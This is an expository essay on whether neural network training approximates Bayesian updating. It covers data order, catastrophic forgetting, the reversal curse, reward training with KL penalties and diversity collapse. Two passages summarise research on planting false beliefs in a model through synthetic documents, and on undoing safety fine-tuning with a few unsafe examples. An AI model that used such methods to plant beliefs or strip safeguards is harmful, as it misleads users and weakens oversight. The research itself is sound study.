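Suppose a model starts at $p = 0.5$ and trains on ten x's and ten other tokens with a learning rate of 0.1. If the x's come first, $p$ rises to 0.83 and then falls to 0.29. If they come last, $p$ ends at 0.71. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over $p$ predicts 0.5 in both cases. Each SGD step shrinks the influence of all earlier examples by 10%, so the last of the 20 examples has about seven times as much influence as the first.

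The problem is hard to see in a long shuffled stream because the most recent examples are a fair sample of the whole. There, $p$ fluctuates around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.11 at this learning rate and 0.011 at a rate of 0.001. The problem becomes visible in staged training, where all the data of one kind comes last. After a million x's, 44 other tokens lower $p$ from nearly 1 to below 0.01, while the Bayesian still predicts x with probability 0.99996. Dearnaley blamed an error of this kind for the large effects of fine-tuning.

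The failure depends on the learning rate. If the rate at step $t$ is $1/(t+2)$, $p$ equals the Bayesian's prediction after every step, whatever the order of the examples. But no such schedule exists for networks in general, and developers usually choose a new learning rate for each stage of training instead of letting the old one shrink further.

A learner that fails the test could still be Bayesian in a looser sense. If the source of the data may change over time, recent examples are better evidence about its current state. But anyone who defends a network this way has to specify what kind of change it allows for, since otherwise any forgetting would count as Bayesian.

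### Forgetting, and a Bayesian repair

A network that learns task A and then task B often loses its ability to do A, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They made each task by applying the same pixel scrambling to every image, and used a different scrambling for each task. Under plain SGD, accuracy on the first task dropped once training on the second began. They point out that networks do not forget when training mixes examples from all the tasks. When mixed training succeeds, the network has enough capacity for every task, so the forgetting must come from the order of the data rather than a lack of capacity.

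A Bayesian can move on from A without keeping its data:

$$\log p(w \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid w) + \log p(w \mid A) + \text{constant}.$$

In Bayesian learning, the posterior from task A becomes the prior for task B. Plain SGD on task B minimises only the loss on B, so task A affects the result only through the starting weights, and further training reduces that influence.

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, puts an approximation of the missing term back. It treats the posterior from A as a Gaussian centred on the solution $w_A^*$ and ignores interactions between weights. The loss becomes

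$$L(w) = L_B(w) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(w_i - w_{A,i}^*)^2.$$

The Fisher information $F_i$ measures how sharply the loss on A rises when weight $i$ changes, and $\lambda$ sets how much A matters compared with B. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its value after task A, more strongly for weights that A depends on. Suppose two weights are at 0 after task A, and training on B alone would move both to 1, with the loss on B having a curvature of 10 in each weight. With $\lambda = 1$, a weight with $F_i = 100$ moves only to 0.09, while one with $F_i = 1$ moves to 0.91.

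In the one-parameter model, EWC gives exactly 0.5 in both orders because the loss is quadratic. The loss of a deep network isn't, but EWC still helped a great deal. It kept accuracy high on the old digit tasks while the network learned new ones, whereas penalizing changes to every weight equally left the network too little freedom to learn B properly. In a second experiment, agents trained on ten Atari games in stretches learned to play several with EWC, but never more than one without it. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments under the same title and also found that EWC led to much less forgetting, but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

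EWC's success is some evidence against claim (a), that SGD's final weights look like draws from the posterior. EWC must add the old posterior by hand, which suggests that ordinary training on B doesn't account for it.

### Traces of order in language models

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, ran something close to the order test on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, replaced the names with random strings, and fine-tuned the model on six groups of people in sequence. A simple classifier using the model's activations could then distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people it had not seen. When they mixed all six groups from the start, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

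They then trained the sequential model on the mixed data for 30 more passes. Nothing in that training rewarded keeping the groups apart, yet the classifier still reached about 63%. A posterior over weights contains no information about the order of the examples, so this is direct evidence against (a) for this model. It is weaker evidence about (b), the claim about functions, because activations can differ without changing the model's answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that nothing in gradient descent pushes the model to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the objective. They also showed that the model can use this information. After they fine-tuned it to report the stage at which it had learned about a person, it could do so with about 80% accuracy for people who weren't in the fine-tuning data.

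Other experiments test how easily later training undoes earlier training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of unsafe replies or negative reviews. Models given more examples in the first stage started out better, but they declined faster in the second stage and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

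The crossing of the curves is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior on how often replies should be safe would estimate the rate at 0.91 after seeing 1,000 safe examples and 100 unsafe ones, and at 0.99 after 10,000 safe examples and 100 unsafe ones. Additional safe examples never lower that estimate.

Ji and colleagues explain the rebound with a theorem about data compression, in which a small disturbance changes a model's fit to a dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. The pretraining corpus is much larger than the safety data, so the model's fit to the safety data should worsen most. But the theorem assumes a model trained on all the data pooled together, so it doesn't account for order, whereas the experiments trained models in stages. The corpus isn't in the loss during the negative fine-tuning, so whatever pulls the model back must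 be in the weights.

In their other experiment, they trained early checkpoints from a fine-tuning run on the replies of later checkpoints from the same run, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' replies gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). I don't find this convincing as evidence of a pull toward pretraining, because the two directions use different target texts, and one set may be easier to predict.

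Timing also matters during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that, under ordinary sampling, base models were safest when the interventions began 20% or 60% of the way through. Under a different sampling method, models were easiest to steer toward safe answers when the interventions began at the start. The comparison does not isolate the effect of order, because the starting point can also change how much of each kind of text the model sees.

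### Facts that work in one direction

Word order within a sentence raises a related problem. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, always putting the name first for some facts and the description first for others.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
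|---|---|---|
| name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% |
| description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

In the reverse direction, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt.

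The model does not update on facts the way a sensible reader would. After reading "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time", such a reader would raise the probability of "the director of A Journey Through Time is Daphne Barrington", since people often state facts in both orders. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a true one, but the descriptions here were meant to fit only one person, so the reversed sentences should be true.

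The reversal curse rules out the idea that the network's prior resembles a thoughtful reader's, but training could still follow Bayes' rule over weights. Suppose one weight stores the link from name to description, another stores the link back, and the prior treats the two as independent. Sentences that put the name first are then evidence about the first weight only, so even exact Bayesian updating would leave the second unchanged. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model. When the training data runs in only one direction, the part of the weight matrix needed for the other direction stays at zero.

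The training objective can change this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on a task where Llama scored 0%. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that such methods succeed only when training also makes the network predict the first-mentioned item, and that the network still seemed to store the two directions separately. More data does not reliably fix the problem either. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that it persists after training on trillions of tokens, because most things are rarely mentioned in text. They propose training on every text both forwards and backwards.

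### Plausible and implausible facts

Bayes' rule also predicts that a learner needs more evidence for an unlikely claim than for a likely one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the fact were true, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

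Training succeeded in implanting plausible falsehoods. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F used that temperature in related tasks and defended it when challenged. More outrageous claims, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance, were much more fragile. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths using a smaller model's activations. The classifiers failed to detect any of the false events dated after the model's training data ended, and three of the five dated before, but they detected most of the less plausible claims.

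The direction of this result fits Bayes' rule, but its size is hard to explain. If each document were independent and raised the odds of the claim by only 1%, 40,000 of them would multiply the odds by about $10^{173}$, enough to overcome any reasonable prior. A Bayesian could remain doubtful only by suspecting that the documents had a common origin, such as a single forger. Training may have taught the model something like that, but any learner whose existing knowledge conflicts with the new claim might show the same pattern.

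The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model with a single belief about gravity should give the same answer in both cases. The result is easier to reconcile with claim (c), because a physics problem and a request for criticism are different contexts, and each kind of text may come from a different sort of author.

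Evidence in the prompt also affects a model differently from evidence in training. Slocum and colleagues wrote the most convincing prompts they could for the same facts, and the models acted on the facts but gave them up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) narrowed the gap by fine-tuning a model on documents about many different facts, with each document's fact stated at the top. The resulting model came close to one trained on a single fact in some tests and fell short in others.

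### Reward in place of evidence

All the training so far in this account shows the model text to imitate. In *reinforcement learning* (RL) the model writes the text itself, a person or program gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The usual objective also has a penalty for leaving the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

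Here $r(x)$ is the reward for text $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for $r(x)$ and substitute the result into $J$. That leaves

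$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*),$$

which is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood.

Suppose a context has a prior probability of 0.05, and every text from it earns a reward of 1 while all other texts earn 0:

| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Final probability of the context |
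|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.999 |

Texts with the same reward keep their relative odds, just as two explanations do when they fit the data equally well. If each stage starts from the previous stage's model, the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ from different stages multiply, so the exact optimum passes the order test.

The reward is still not evidence in the ordinary sense. Suppose a rater approves 90% of texts from the rare context and 30% of the others. One approval of a text from an unknown context is then real evidence, and it multiplies the odds of the rare context by three. The factor in the table depends instead on $\beta$, which the developer picks. Changing $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the factor from 55 to 22,000, though the texts and the rater are the same. Korbak and colleagues describe the evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal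 for the reward, which nobody has observed. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a weak penalty amounts to treating this imaginary observation as the absolute truth.

Reward training also differs from Bayesian updating when it is repeated. A Bayesian who rereads old evidence doesn't change her beliefs, but if a developer takes the optimum at $\beta = 0.25$ as the new starting model and trains again on the same reward, the context's probability rises from 0.74 to 0.994.

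The result is a theorem about an objective and would hold for any method that reached the optimum, so it is not evidence that SGD approximates Bayesian learning. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not explain some regularities of real training, such as why reward grows roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

### Collapse with and without the penalty

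Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the texts with the highest reward. A text that scores 0.99 gets zero probability if another scores 1. With the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, the same difference changes their relative odds by only about 10%. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that without the penalty, variety keeps falling during training, and that the penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy.

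*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the exact optimum gives some probability to everything the starting model allows, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This is true only in a formal sense, because at $\beta = 0.1$ in the table, all the other contexts together keep less than a thousandth of the probability.

Penalties in practice are often weaker still. *PrAg-PO* (2026) treats 0.04 as a strong setting, and the factor for a reward difference of 1 would then be 72 billion. That figure doesn't apply exactly, because the algorithm in those experiments rescales the rewards. Even this penalty delayed the collapse of training, but it also noticeably lowered accuracy, so developers have a reason to use a weaker one.

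Real networks may also be unable to represent the ideal mixture. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a small $\beta$ then leads to collapse. Suppose the network can either succeed 85% of the time with varied answers, at a KL divergence of 1 nat from the starting model, or 95% of the time with repetitive ones, at 5 nats. The repetitive option scores higher once $\beta$ is below 0.025.

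The direction of the KL divergence makes rare contexts even easier to lose. The penalty averages over texts that the new model writes, so it hardly reflects texts that the model has stopped writing. Removing a context with a prior of 0.05 adds only 0.05 nats to the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the objective by 0.005, so a slightly larger gain in average reward from other contexts can outweigh it. The exact optimum would keep the context if its reward were as high as the others', but the training signal for keeping it is weak. *ARMOR* (2026) measured the divergence in both directions and found that a stronger penalty sharply reduced the divergence in the penalized direction. The divergence in the other direction, which is more sensitive to lost texts, fell much more slowly.

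Reversing the direction of the penalty preserves more variety. Under the formula in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), the less rewarded contexts in the table would keep about 9% instead of 0.09% at $\beta = 0.1$, though they would still vanish as $\beta$ approaches zero.

### What is left for rare contexts

*RL's Razor* (2025) found that RL damaged a model's earlier abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did, for the same performance on the new task, and that the KL divergence from the starting model predicted the damage. Later evidence for the second finding is mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and damage. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that the correlation was often negative on one of two datasets, though it had only six data points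 per case.

A model can forget less and still lose variety. Tests of forgetting usually measure whether the model can still get the right answer, so a model that always answers in the same voice can do well on them.

Reward is not the only cause of the loss of diversity. *PRISM* (2026) summarises work in which both supervised fine-tuning and RL made output more repetitive. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from every stage, through three lines of post-training. It concluded that the loss is in the weights, not in the format in which the model reasons before answering. Supervised data could cause some of this loss even in a Bayesian learner, because thousands of replies in one style are good evidence that the assistant writes in that style.

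If later training changes only the prior over contexts, a long enough prompt can restore a context that has become improbable. A context with a prior of 0.05 needs about 3 nats of evidence to reach even odds, while one that training has reduced to a millionth needs about 14. If each token of the prompt supplies 0.1 nats, the first needs roughly 30 tokens and the second 140. But if training has also damaged the network's ability to recognise the context or to write in it, a longer prompt will not restore that ability.
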